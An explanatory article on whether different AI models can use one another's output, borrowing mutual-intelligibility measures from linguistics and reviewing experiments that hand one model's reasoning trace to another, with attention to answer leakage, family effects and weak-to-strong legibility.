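# Mutual intelligibility between AI systems: whether different models understand one another, and how to measure it

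## What it means for one AI system to understand another

Mutual intelligibility between AI systems is the degree to which models with different designs and training can use one another's output. This matters in practice because models now read a great deal of text written by other models. For example, one model plans a task and another carries it out, or one works through a problem and another checks the working. The model that produces a message is the sender, and the model that has to use it is the receiver. A sender is intelligible to a receiver to the extent that its message changes the receiver's behaviour in the way the content warrants. Intelligibility is mutual when this holds in both directions and neither model has first been trained on the other's messages.

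The term "mutual intelligibility" comes from linguistics, where researchers have measured it between human languages since the early 1950s. They have already run into many of the problems that can arise in tests with models.

### The idea in linguistics

Danish and Swedish are mutually intelligible, meaning that a Dane and a Swede can each speak their own language and, with some effort, understand each other. American linguists who worked on indigenous languages used mutual intelligibility as a criterion, classifying two varieties as dialects of one language if their speakers understood each other and as separate languages otherwise. As Gooskens and van Heuven point out in *Mutual Intelligibility* (2021), the criterion fails on a dialect continuum, a chain of varieties across a territory in which neighbours understand each other but people at the two ends do not. Even if A and B understand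 each other, and B and C do too, A and C may not.

The same linguists assumed that understanding is equal in both directions. When they found a difference, they attributed it to faulty measurement or to one side's greater contact with the other, and they averaged the two directions into one score. In an example from Gooskens and van Heuven, one speaker understands 90 per cent of what the other says, but the other understands only 50 per cent in return. The average of 70 per cent suggests a workable conversation, but the conversation may well break down. Gooskens (2024), in *Mutual Intelligibility between Closely Related Languages*, mentions the simple remedy of reporting the lower of the two scores.

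Comprehension between Dutch and Afrikaans is well studied and lopsided. In *Mutual comprehensibility of written Afrikaans and Dutch*, Gooskens and van Bezooijen (2006) gave 32 Dutch and 33 South African secondary-school pupils newspaper articles in the other language with twenty words removed. The pupils had ten minutes to put the words back, choosing from an alphabetical list above the text. This is called a cloze test, and it measures comprehension because someone who follows the text can tell which word belongs in which gap. The Dutch pupils placed 66.5 per cent of the words correctly in Afrikaans, while the South African pupils placed 14.3 per cent correctly in Dutch.

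Each group also took the test in its own language. The Dutch scored 97.7 per cent and the South Africans only 64.1. The researchers could not determine why; perhaps the topics interested the South Africans less, or they had less practice with such tests. Part of the 52-point gap between the groups may therefore have nothing to do with the languages. Measured as a drop from the own-language score, the Dutch pupils lost 31.2 points and the South Africans 49.8, which leaves a gap of just under 19 points.

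Dutch readers understand Afrikaans more easily than South African readers understand Dutch, largely because of vocabulary. Dutch has two words for "often", *vaak* and *dikwijls*, and Afrikaans has *dikwels*. A Dutch reader who sees *dikwels* thinks of *dikwijls*, but a South African reader who sees *vaak* has no similar Afrikaans word to help. The researchers counted 17.3 per cent of the words in the Dutch texts as having no related word that a South African reader would know, compared with 2.1 per cent of the Afrikaans words for a Dutch reader.

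Comparing the vocabularies without testing pupils would take much less work. A common measure is Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another, divided by the length of the two words once aligned. Afrikaans *dogtertjie* ("little daughter") becomes Dutch *dochtertje* in three steps over eleven positions, a distance of 27.3 per cent. But the distance is the same from Dutch to Afrikaans, so it cannot show when one side understands more than the other.

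Portuguese listeners understand Spanish better than Spanish listeners understand Portuguese, although the two vocabularies are about equally similar in both directions. *Are Mutually Intelligible Languages Easier to Translate?* (Friedland, Zeltser and Levy, 2022) compares an automatic measure of vocabulary similarity with the results of a listening test. The vocabulary scores are 86.4 in one direction and 84.6 in the other. For the listening test, Gooskens, van Heuven and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual intelligibility between closely related languages in Europe*, played short texts in 16 languages to 1,833 people over the web, with a beep in place of one word in each fragment. Portuguese listeners with little exposure to Spanish filled 62.0 per cent of the gaps correctly, and Spanish listeners with little exposure to Portuguese filled 35.7 per cent. Gooskens and colleagues suspect that the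 reduced syllables and many vowels of Portuguese make it harder to understand by ear, which a comparison of vocabularies doesn't measure.

A distance, then, at best predicts comprehension. Measuring comprehension requires a receiver, human or not, to do something with a message. Nieder and List (2024), in *A Computational Model for the Assessment of Mutual Intelligibility Among Closely Related Languages*, trained a very simple network to map the sounds of 339 German words directly to their meanings, then tested it on the related English words. It picked the right meaning for 68 per cent of them. When they trained on English and tested on German, it was right for 48 per cent. Both runs used the same word pairs, so any single distance between the two word lists would be the same in both directions.

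Linguists also learned to distrust raw comprehension scores. Gooskens and van Heuven advise trying the questions on people who have not seen the text, in case general knowledge is enough to answer them. Scores can also be low for trivial reasons. *Methods for measuring intelligibility* (2024), a chapter of Gooskens's book, describes a Scandinavian test that used a text about frogs. The word for "frog" is *frø* in Danish, *frosk* in Norwegian and *groda* in Swedish, and listeners who missed that one word could not answer the questions about the text.

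### From languages to models

Gooskens and van Heuven hold that testing intelligibility between two languages is in principle the same as testing it between two speakers of one language, because intelligibility is always between a particular speaker and a particular listener. The idea can therefore also apply to models, which mostly exchange messages in a language both have learned.

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its architecture is the design of its network. The transformer, used in most current language models, refers directly to the earlier text at each step, whereas a state-space model keeps a running summary of fixed size. Training sets the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally from the weights and a given input, so they change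 with the input while the weights stay fixed. A tokenizer first splits the text into the units the model processes, and one tokenizer may keep a word whole while another splits it into three. A chain of thought, or trace, is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A model family is a group of models from one developer or one line of descent, which usually share a design, a tokenizer and much of their training data.

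Two models can be "different" in several largely unrelated ways. Two models with the same design, trained on the same text from different random starting weights, will differ only in their weights, but will differ in all of them. Small and large models in the same family have different numbers of weights but often share a tokenizer. Models from two developers usually differ in tokenizer and in the mix of training data, though both mixes will contain much of the same public web. A transformer and a state-space model differ in architecture but might still share data and a tokenizer. Most tests so far compare open-weight transformers, whose developers have published the weights, so a result "across different models" usually covers different families but seldom different architectures. Such a result is hard to interpret without knowing which of these differences the test included.

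Understanding also depends on the kind of message. Text passes easily between models with different tokenizers because the receiver splits it up with its own tokenizer. Activations have no such common form, and a list of 4,000 numbers from one network does not even fit into another that works with 3,000.

### The sender-by-receiver table

Most tests of intelligibility between models have the same form. The receiver answers a set of questions alone, then answers them again with a message from the sender, and the experimenter subtracts:

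gain from sender S to receiver R = R's accuracy with S's message − R's accuracy without it

Repeating this for every pair gives a table of gains, with senders down the side and receivers across the top. In the invented example below, three models, A, B and C, answer 1,000 questions. Each sender writes out its working on a question, and each receiver gets the question along with that working. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with the gain in percentage points in brackets.

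| Invented figures | A receives | B receives | C receives | Mean gain by sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 72 | 51 | 40 | |
| Message from A | 84 (+12) | 75 (+24) | 58 (+18) | +18 |
| Message from B | 78 (+6) | 60 (+9) | 61 (+21) | +12 |
| Message from C | 72 (0) | 57 (+6) | 43 (+3) | +3 |
| Mean gain by receiver | +6 | +13 | +14 | +11 |

In the diagonal cells, each model receives its own working in a fresh session. These cells correspond to the own-language score in the Dutch and Afrikaans test.

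B and C are the lopsided pair, since C gains 21 points from B's messages and B gains 6 from C's. Averaging the two gains to 13.5 would hide this difference, as averaging does for languages. Some of the difference could come from unequal room for improvement, because B starts at 51 and can gain at most 49 points, while C starts at 40 and can gain up to 60. But the asymmetry remains after dividing each gain by the room available, which gives 35 per cent for C and 12 per cent for B.

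A is a strong sender. Its messages raise every receiver's score, its own included, much as Spanish was the easiest language for Romance listeners in the survey by Gooskens and colleagues, with a mean of 57.2 per cent correct against 12.5 for Romanian. A large gain from a strong sender is thus weak evidence of any special fit between it and one receiver. A rough way to look for such a fit is to work out the gain one would expect from the sender's average and the receiver's average, and compare:

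expected gain = sender's mean + receiver's mean − overall mean

The predicted gain from B's messages to C is 12 + 14 − 11 = 15, but the actual gain is 21. The predicted gain from A's messages to C is 18 + 14 − 11 = 21, but the actual gain is 18. C gains more from B's messages than from A's, although A is the stronger sender on average. Something about the pairing of B and C helps, perhaps because they belong to the same model family.

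On a small test, these surpluses would be indistinguishable from chance. With 100 questions, chance moves a score near 50 per cent by about 5 percentage points in either direction (one standard error, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100)). With 1,000 questions, it moves the score by about 1.6.

The zero where C sends and A receives may mean that A could not understand C's messages, or that A understood them but found nothing useful in them, since C alone is right only 40 per cent of the time. The table cannot distinguish between these explanations. Linguists avoid this problem by holding the content fixed. Gooskens and colleagues had translators put the same four English texts into all 16 languages. The equivalent for models is to give every sender the same correct solution and have each write it out in its own way.

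### Four look-alikes

A gain in the table can also arise without comprehension, or with much less of it than the number suggests.

Suppose A ends every message with its answer. A receiver could then skip the reasoning and copy the answer. If it always did so, it would score 72, the same as A alone, and B's score of 75 with A's messages is suspiciously close to that. C's score of 61 with B's messages is harder to explain by copying, because copying B on every question would yield only 51. But C might copy only when it has no good answer of its own. Researchers call this problem answer leakage, and experiments with real traces have to control for it. They can delete the answer, or keep the reasoning and put a wrong answer at the end. A receiver that follows the reasoning should keep most of its gain after the deletion and should not adopt the wrong answer.

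The receiver's own competence is easier to control for. A scores 72 both with C's messages and with no message, so C's messages do not raise its score. C scores only 61 with B's messages, so comparing final scores alone would wrongly suggest that A understands C's messages better than C understands B's. Subtracting the receiver's score without a message corrects for this, much like testing comprehension questions on people who have not read the text. The subtraction does not correct for the effect of extra text of any kind, which may lead a model to work longer on a question and can thereby raise its score whatever the text contains. A message of equal length about a different question is therefore a better baseline than no message.

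If B and C belong to the same family, they have learned from many of the same pages and will often give the same answer, sometimes the same wrong answer, without any contact. Agreement between two models is therefore poor evidence that either understands the other. The improvement in C's score when it receives a message from B is better evidence, since C's score without the message already reflects what C learned in training. Even so, a few words from B may be enough to make C recall a solution that both models met in training, which C then reproduces without following B's argument. Tests that use material neither model can have seen, such as invented facts or newly generated puzzles, mostly avoid this problem.

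Similar internals can also be mistaken for understanding, though they involve no message. B and C may represent the same inputs in much the same relations to one another, and researchers have several measures of this representational similarity. These measures usually give one figure for a pair, the same in both directions, and such a figure cannot explain a gain of 21 points one way and 6 the other. Similar internals may well make comprehension easier, as shared vocabulary does between speakers of Spanish and Portuguese, but one model understands another only when it receives something from the other and uses it.

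### First contact and training

Linguists separate inherent intelligibility, which rests on the resemblance between two languages, from acquired intelligibility, which comes from lessons or exposure. In the survey by Gooskens and colleagues, Swedish listeners scored 37.0 per cent on German overall, but those with little exposure and no lessons scored 13.1. Under the same restriction, Portuguese listeners' scores on Spanish fell from 77.4 to 62.0 per cent, while Spanish listeners' scores on Portuguese fell only from 37.2 to 35.7. Exposure explains most of how well Swedes understand German, but rather little of the asymmetry between Spanish and Portuguese.

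The distinction between understanding at first contact and understanding after training matters even more for models, because training can make almost anything intelligible to them. If two networks train together and every success strengthens whatever signals they happened to use, they can settle on an arbitrary code, and a high score then shows only that the code was learnable. A first-contact test measures how much a receiver can do with a message from a sender whose output it has never trained on, which is mutual intelligibility in the strict sense. Researchers should state which of the two conditions they tested.

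Ease of learning is still worth measuring, and it seems to correlate loosely with resemblance. Friedland and colleagues trained small transformers to translate between five Romance languages and measured how quickly each reached its final quality as the training data grew. Across the twenty directions, this speed correlated at 0.54 with similarity of vocabulary but at only 0.22 with human scores on the listening test. The correlation with human scores rose to 0.59 when they left out the directions that start from Romanian. They did so because Romanians get a good deal of exposure to the other languages, but they decided on the exclusion after looking at the plot, so the higher figure deserves some caution.

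It is hard to test understanding without prior exposure, in people or in models. Gooskens and colleagues could not find young Dutch adults who had never learned English, and their Dutch listeners scored 94.0 per cent on it. Current language models learn from a public web that now contains large amounts of text by other models, and developers sometimes deliberately train one model on another's output. Even a receiver that only gets three sample messages in its prompt has had some exposure, although its weights have not changed. Gooskens treats the difference between inherent intelligibility, which requires no exposure, and acquired intelligibility as gradual among people, and the same seems right for models.

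She also describes mediated intelligibility, in which people understand a language through a third language they already know. For example, Estonians who know Russian can follow Ukrainian because the two languages are similar. Similarly, two models that write to each other in English both learned it from people, so a good score between them may reflect that shared training more than any similarity between the models.

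### Use and understanding

An experiment can settle whether the content of a message, rather than its mere presence or its last line, governs what the receiver does next. The tests described here are meant to support only that claim. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a person with a complete enough rulebook could answer notes in Chinese correctly without knowing any Chinese, and a receiver with a large gain might be in the same position. This is a serious objection to broader claims about what a model grasps or experiences.

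Some tests of use are also more demanding than others. Gooskens and van Heuven distinguish recognising words from understanding them. A listener can accurately write down a nonsense sentence from dictation just by recognising the words, but has to understand the claim that most babies weigh more than a grown elephant to reject it. For models, the more demanding test is to alter one step of the sender's message and check whether the receiver's answer changes to the one that follows from the altered step. A receiver might pass that test on thousands of unfamiliar messages and still lack understanding in Searle's sense, but in that case no further test of its behaviour would reveal the lack.

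## Giving one model's full reasoning to another

A trace is ordinary text, so an experimenter can copy one model's trace and have a second model answer the same question from it.

In the usual procedure, model A receives a question and writes its trace. The experimenter then gives model B the same question and puts A's trace where B would normally write its own. Reasoning models put special markers before and after their reasoning, so the experimenter adds the closing marker after A's trace, and B goes straight to its answer. Nothing in the text indicates that another model wrote the reasoning. For the baseline score, B answers with nothing between the markers.

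### Agreement on medical calculations

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, ran this procedure with five open-weight transformers: Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, OpenThinker-7B, GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The models come from different developers, but all except OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B may be from Alibaba's Qwen line. Nemotron and DAPO have Qwen in their names, and Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, trace QwQ-32B and the later OpenThinker3 models to Qwen2.5.

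The main test used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, each with a patient note and a request for a clinical value. In a second test, the models had to work out an instruction from five input-output examples. To limit answer leakage, Pal and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, delete every sentence that gave the answer and leave the rest word for word.

They measured two things:

accuracy = I(B(x | z), a)

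consistency = Σ I(B(x | z), l(x | z)), summed over the models l in the group

Here x is the question, z is A's trace, a is the correct answer, and B(x | z) is B's answer to x when given z. On the medical questions, I is 1 if two answers match exactly and 0 if they don't. Pal and colleagues report consistency as an average over pairs of models. Five models form ten pairs. If three models answer 12 and two answer 16, three pairs agree on 12 and one pair agrees on 16, so consistency is 40 per cent, whatever the correct answer is.

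On the medical questions, consistency rose from a baseline of 25 per cent to 66 per cent when the models shared a trace. A single model gave the same answer on only 20 to about 50 per cent of the questions across different ways of sampling its own reasoning. The rise on the second test was smaller, from 54 to 62 per cent, and came from traces that several models wrote together, with two models proposing the next few words and a third picking the continuation it rated most probable.

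Some of the extra agreement was on wrong answers. Models given the same faulty trace reached the same incorrect value, even when the trace did not contain it. This is better evidence of comprehension than a rise in correct answers, because models can reach a correct answer independently. Two models are much less likely to reach the same wrong answer by chance, so the trace probably led them to it.

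The table shows the percentage of the 100 medical questions that each receiving model answered correctly when given each sender's reasoning. Stated answers were removed from the traces, and the figures in brackets are the gains over empty reasoning.

| | Nemotron receives | OpenThinker receives | GPT-OSS receives | QwQ receives | DAPO receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
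| Trace from Nemotron | 14 (+4) | 15 (−3) | 24 (−21) | 30 (−6) | 34 (−4) |
| Trace from OpenThinker | 21 (+11) | 24 (+6) | 26 (−19) | 26 (−10) | 25 (−13) |
| Trace from GPT-OSS | 26 (+16) | 44 (+26) | 43 (−2) | 40 (+4) | 44 (+6) |
| Trace from QwQ | 34 (+24) | 37 (+19) | 39 (−6) | 38 (+2) | 37 (−1) |
| Trace from DAPO | 31 (+21) | 40 (+22) | 39 (−6) | 40 (+4) | 41 (+3) |

The two small models gain a lot from the three larger models' reasoning. OpenThinker scores 24 with its own reasoning and 44 with GPT-OSS's. The larger models gain almost nothing from any model's reasoning, including their own, so their results are little evidence of whether they can follow a trace. Most of the gains in the last three columns are also small enough to be due to chance, given only 100 questions.

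One of the large negative numbers comes from GPT-OSS, whose score falls from 45 to 24 when it receives the reasoning of a model less than a tenth of its size. The weaker model's trace clearly influences GPT-OSS, which often fails to reject the trace when it is faulty. High consistency can therefore occur alongside poor judgement about which reasoning to accept.

Deleting the stated answers from the traces affected receivers differently. Nemotron scored 10 with no reasoning, 39 with GPT-OSS's complete traces, and 26 with the answers deleted, so 13 of the 29 points it gained from the complete traces depended on the stated answers. OpenThinker scored 40 before the deletion and 44 after. The deletion is an imperfect control because the trace may still contain the calculation that produces the answer. For example, if a question asks for the anion gap (a patient's sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate),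 deleting "the answer is 12" may leave "140 − (104 + 24)" in the trace, and the receiver then only has to do the arithmetic.

Pal and colleagues also retrained two small models on medical calculations using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and passed their traces to the same five receivers. Llama-3.2-3B's own accuracy rose from 12 to 45 per cent. Its receivers' accuracy rose from 25 to 44 per cent, and their consistency from 25 to 46 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's own accuracy rose less, from 11 to 18 per cent. Its receivers reached the same answer much more often, with consistency rising from 11 to 39 per cent, but they were no more accurate (30 per cent before, 29 after).

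A small user study compared these results with human opinion. Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers rated traces from four sources for clarity, ease of following and confidence that they had understood them, and ranked them overall. Traces that produced more agreement between models also got better ratings, and this agreement tracked the ratings more closely than accuracy did. But four sources are very few for a correlation, and the participants never used the traces to solve problems, mainly because many lacked the medical knowledge. However, people rated GPT-OSS's traces more than a point lower for clarity than DAPO's on a five-point scale, though the two helped the receiving models about equally, so a trace can apparently be less legible to people than to models.

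### Models from the same family

If shared training makes traces easier to use, a model should do better with a trace from its own model family than with one from another family. *CoT-X* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the largest table of results on this question. It covers four DeepSeek-R1 models and four Qwen3 models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. Each model answered questions using the reasoning of all eight, including its own. The resulting 64 pairs were tested on 7,501 multiple-choice questions from Japanese national medical licensing exams.

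Pairs of models from the same family did up to 10 per cent better than pairs from different families. The pattern also held when Bi and colleagues translated the questions into Chinese and English. A general difference in skill cannot explain this pattern. If Qwen3 models were better receivers overall, they would also beat DeepSeek receivers on DeepSeek's traces, but they did worse.

Qwen3 models given DeepSeek reasoning mostly scored above 70 per cent, while DeepSeek models given Qwen3 reasoning scored around 65. Bi and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning may be more universally interpretable. But these are final scores with no baseline subtracted, so the gap may only show that the Qwen3 models are better at answering the questions. On mathematics problems, Li and Goyal found that Qwen3-8B scores 79.1 per cent on its own, compared with 64.6 for the DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion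 weights. A similar lead on the medical questions could easily account for a 5-point difference.

The receivers also saw only shortened versions of the traces. A typical trace from the largest DeepSeek model had about 3,000 tokens (the units a tokenizer splits text into), and the receivers got between 64 and 1,024. Qwen3-32B shortened each trace by splitting it into segments, scoring them for importance, keeping the highest-scoring ones and writing short transitions between them. Every message in the table is therefore partly the work of a Qwen3 model, whichever model reasoned first, and this may have favoured Qwen3 receivers.

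Shortening the trace also made answer leakage more likely, because closeness to the final answer counted towards a segment's importance. At 64 tokens, little more than the conclusion and the key evidence remained. Receivers scored 52 per cent on average with these summaries and 37 per cent with the first 64 tokens of the trace. The beginning of a trace seldom contains the answer, so much of this difference may come from receivers copying the answer from the summary.

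Bi and colleagues attribute the family effect to architecture, which seems unlikely here. Both families are transformers, and Li and Goyal list the smaller DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights as Qwen models that learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. The two families probably differ in this test more because of how their developers trained them to reason than because of how the networks are designed.

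Other evidence for a family effect is weak. In Pal and colleagues' medical calculations, the two small receivers averaged 35 per cent with traces from GPT-OSS, the model from outside the family, and 35.5 per cent with traces from either QwQ or DAPO. Li and Goyal gave models unfinished traces on mathematics problems and found no extra benefit when the sender was the model whose traces the receiver had trained on.

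### Cutting the trace into portions

A complete trace contains an approach to the problem, the intermediate steps and usually the answer, so the receiver's final score doesn't indicate which of these it used. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated them by giving receivers more and more of the same trace. The three senders were Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. The four receivers were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-0.6B, SmolLM3-3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. All seven are transformers, but they differ in size, tokenizer and training data, and eight of the twelve sender-receiver pairs combine models from different families.

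Cheng and colleagues cut each trace into ten portions of similar length, at sentence boundaries where possible. They gave the receiver the first portion, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. They tested each of these prefixes in two modes. In one, they closed the reasoning and added a cue that the final answer follows, so the receiver had to answer at once. In the other, they left the reasoning open, so the receiver could continue it before answering. The receiver made five attempts at each prefix, and they took the most common answer.

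With the complete trace, receivers came very close to their senders' accuracy. Averaged over all pairs and both modes, the gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME (an American mathematics competition), 0.46 on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and 3.63 on ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). On its own, Qwen3-0.6B solved 15.6 per cent of the AIME problems, while its senders solved between 70 and 84 per cent. However, the complete traces contained the senders' answers, and the results with prefixes show how much that mattered.

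AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can find the shortest prefix of a trace that contains the correct number. For each case where the sender was right and the receiver was right at least once, Cheng and colleagues recorded the shortest prefix that produced a correct answer. When receivers had to answer at once, most of their success appears to have come from copying. In 94.5 per cent of these cases, the first correct answer came at or after the point where the answer first appeared in the trace. The four receivers' scores also rose almost in step, although the models differ a good deal in ability and come from three families.

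When receivers could continue the reasoning, 88.1 per cent of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer, so the receivers cannot have copied those answers from the trace. The true figure may be higher, because the program also treats the answer as stated when the same number appears earlier by coincidence, for example as an intermediate result.

But the receivers could have got some of these answers without the trace. They could solve between 16 and 46 per cent of the problems alone, and each new prefix gave them another try. Suppose a receiver has a 15 per cent chance of being right at every prefix, however much of the trace it has. If the answer appears in the seventh portion, the receiver has six tries before then and will be right at least once in 62 per cent of cases (1 − 0.85⁶). Repeated tries don't inflate the average score at each prefix, which generally rose as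 receivers got more of the trace, so the early portions did help.

Cheng and colleagues examined 494 prefixes to find out what kind of help they gave. Each prefix ended before the answer and led a receiver to its first correct answer on a problem it had failed without any of the trace. A judge model classified 235 as mainly setting up an approach, 234 as containing actual steps of the derivation, and 25 as mixed or unclear. The researchers checked 50 of these labels by hand and agreed with 42.

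The other two benchmarks give different results. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, and the receivers already know many of the answers. Their scores differ widely before they have seen any of the trace, and their ranking changes little through most of it. Even when they had to answer at once, 64.4 per cent of first correct answers came before the trace gave the answer. This mostly reflects the receivers' own knowledge, whereas on AIME the same pattern would suggest that they were using partial reasoning. A gain on questions like these is therefore weaker evidence of intelligibility.

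In a ZebraLogic puzzle, the solver works out which person lives in which house, who owns which phone and so on, and an answer counts only if the whole grid is right. When receivers had to answer at once, 40.1 per cent of first correct answers came before the trace gave the complete solution. But by then the trace had already stated 82.8 per cent of the individual cells on average, and the receiver only had to fill in the rest. Checking only for the complete solution would have missed most of the leakage in this mode. When receivers could continue, they had seen 37.7 per cent of the cells at their first correct answer.

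### One problem in both modes

In one of the AIME problems in this test, Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack of n tokens. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to count the values of n up to 2024 for which Bob can force a win. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B got it wrong without help. It first got it right when given an early part of GPT-OSS's trace, in the mode where it could continue the reasoning.

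That part of the trace identifies the type of game and states the rule that a stack of n is lost for the player to move if stacks of n − 1 and n − 4 are both winning for whoever moves next. It includes a plan to work through small cases, but not the pattern or the count.

A receiver that must answer at this point has almost nothing to copy. It would have to work out a three-digit number from the rule without writing anything down, which small models can rarely do.

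A receiver that can continue has a clear next step, which is to apply the rule:

- A stack of 0 is lost, because the other player has just taken the last token.
- 1 is winning, since taking 1 leaves 0.
- 2 is lost, since the only move leaves 1, which is winning for the opponent.
- 3 and 4 are winning, since they can leave 2 and 0.
- 5 is lost, since its moves leave 4 and 1, both winning.
- 6 is winning, since it can leave 5, and 7 is lost, since its moves leave 6 and 3.

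The lost stacks are 0, 2, 5, 7 and so on, the numbers that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. From 1 to 2024, 404 numbers leave a remainder of 0 and 405 leave a remainder of 2, so the answer is 809. The receiver did the calculation itself but got the method from the sender.

Once the trace reaches "404 + 405 = 809", both modes give the right answer, so a correct answer no longer shows whether the receiver could have used the rule.

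### Evidence that the receiver followed the reasoning

A high score with a complete trace therefore shows only that the trace contained what the receiver needed, which may be just the stated answer. Li and Goyal found the correct answer in 18.6 per cent of the guiding traces they gave to weaker models, even though they had cut those traces short.

Agreement between receivers isn't a reliable sign that a prefix is sufficient either. Cheng and colleagues tested this on AIME by stopping at the first prefix on which all four receivers agreed and taking the shared answer. When receivers had to answer at once, accuracy was 11.9 points below the sender's own. In a third of the cases where all four agreed, the trace had not yet stated the answer. Waiting until the same agreement held for two prefixes in a row removed the loss, but by then the trace had stated the answer in 91.7 per cent of cases,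 so agreement was reliable mainly when the receivers could copy the answer from the trace.

Faulty reasoning is a better test of whether a receiver follows a trace, as when Pal and colleagues' receivers gave the same wrong values. An experimenter could also plant an error. If the trace for the token game said that players remove 1 or 3 tokens, the lost stacks would be the even numbers and the answer would be 1,012. A receiver that answered 1,012 would have followed the trace. An answer of 809 would be harder to interpret, because the receiver also has the original question and may have corrected the mistake or ignored the trace.

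Most of these receivers had also already trained on long traces similar in style to the ones they had to use, if not from the same sender. Li and Goyal note that Qwen3-1.7B learned from the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, and the DeepSeek-R1 models of this size all learned from R1's traces. Their success is therefore partly what linguists call acquired intelligibility.

A successful handover also doesn't show that the sender reached its answer by the reasoning it wrote down. A model can write a sound derivation that had little to do with how it arrived at its answer, and a receiver can still use that derivation. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat traces only as texts that may or may not help another model. None of these tests measured whether a trace is accurate about the sender, which matters to anyone who reads traces to find out what the sender is doing.

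## Weaker models reading stronger ones

A small model may fail to follow what a large one writes even when both belong to the same family. Asked for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, a strong model might write only "7¹⁰⁰ ≡ 2¹⁰⁰ ≡ 1", where ≡ means "leaves the same remainder as". A weaker model may also need to be told that 2⁴ = 16 leaves a remainder of 1 and that 100 is a multiple of 4. A strong model from an unrelated family could fill in both steps itself, so the obstacle is the weaker model's ability much more than its design.

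Ordinary training does little to prevent such gaps. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, so a model earns the same reward whether it writes out a step or does it internally.

### Transfer utility

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measures transfer utility, which is how well weak receivers do with growing portions of a stronger model's trace. The senders were 12 open-weight reasoning models, from Qwen3-4B up to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. Each answered 5,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Together they produced 84,396 traces. The receivers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion weights, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, neither of which had special training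 in long reasoning.

All of these models are transformers, but no sender comes from Microsoft or Meta. Every pair therefore differs in developer and training data as well as in ability, so the main test cannot isolate the effect of ability.

Roytburg and colleagues cut each correct trace after every third sentence. The receiver continued from the cut for up to 1,024 tokens, and if it gave no answer, they added a cue that forced one. They then sorted the prefixes into 50 bins according to how much of the trace each contained. With X as the set of bins, first-order utility is the average height of the resulting accuracy curve:

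μ(x) = average accuracy of the receivers when given the first x per cent of the sender's traces

first-order utility = (1/|X|) Σ μ(x), summed over the bins x in X

In an invented example with four bins, receivers score 30, 50, 60 and 80 per cent as they get more of sender A's traces, so A's first-order utility is the mean, 55 per cent. With sender B's traces they score 10, 10, 20 and 100 per cent, so B's utility is 35 per cent. B's complete traces are more useful than A's, but receivers score no more than 20 per cent with partial ones.

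The formula does not subtract the receivers' unaided scores, so it is useful for comparing senders but does not measure how much the receivers improve. On MATH, both receivers solve about 21 per cent of the problems without help.

Second-order utility measures how evenly the help is spread over the trace. For each trace, Roytburg and colleagues recorded the first bin in which the receiver answered correctly. If h(x) is the share of traces whose first correct answer falls in bin x, then:

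second-order utility = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log |X|, averaged over the receivers

If a quarter of the first correct answers fall in each of four bins, the result is log 4 / log 4 = 1. If half fall in the third bin and half in the fourth, it is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. If all fall in one bin, it is 0, whichever bin it is. In practice this measure adds little because it is closely tied to trace length and tends to fall as traces get longer. Its rank correlation with length is −0.91, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation.

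### Whether better models write less useful traces

Averaged over the three tasks, GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate sender, at 81 per cent, but ranked eleventh of twelve in first-order utility. Across all senders and tasks, accuracy and first-order utility had a rank correlation of −0.39. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that current training produces traces that work for strong models but are opaque to weaker ones.

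The table shows their results for MATH. The last column leaves out every prefix that already contains the answer.

| Sender | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) | First-order utility (%) | Utility before the answer appears (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96 | 581 | 34.7 | 29.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 748 | 35.9 | 32.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93 | 2,164 | 60.0 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90 | 2,377 | 43.0 | 46.0 |
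| Qwen3-4B | 89 | 2,092 | 41.6 | 45.0 |
| Magistral-Small | 85 | 684 | 34.2 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 3,456 | 54.9 | 50.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84 | 610 | 40.1 | 37.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 | 593 | 39.1 | 37.4 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81 | 4,471 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 79 | 1,318 | 40.6 | 42.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 40 | 1,311 | 52.8 | 55.4 |

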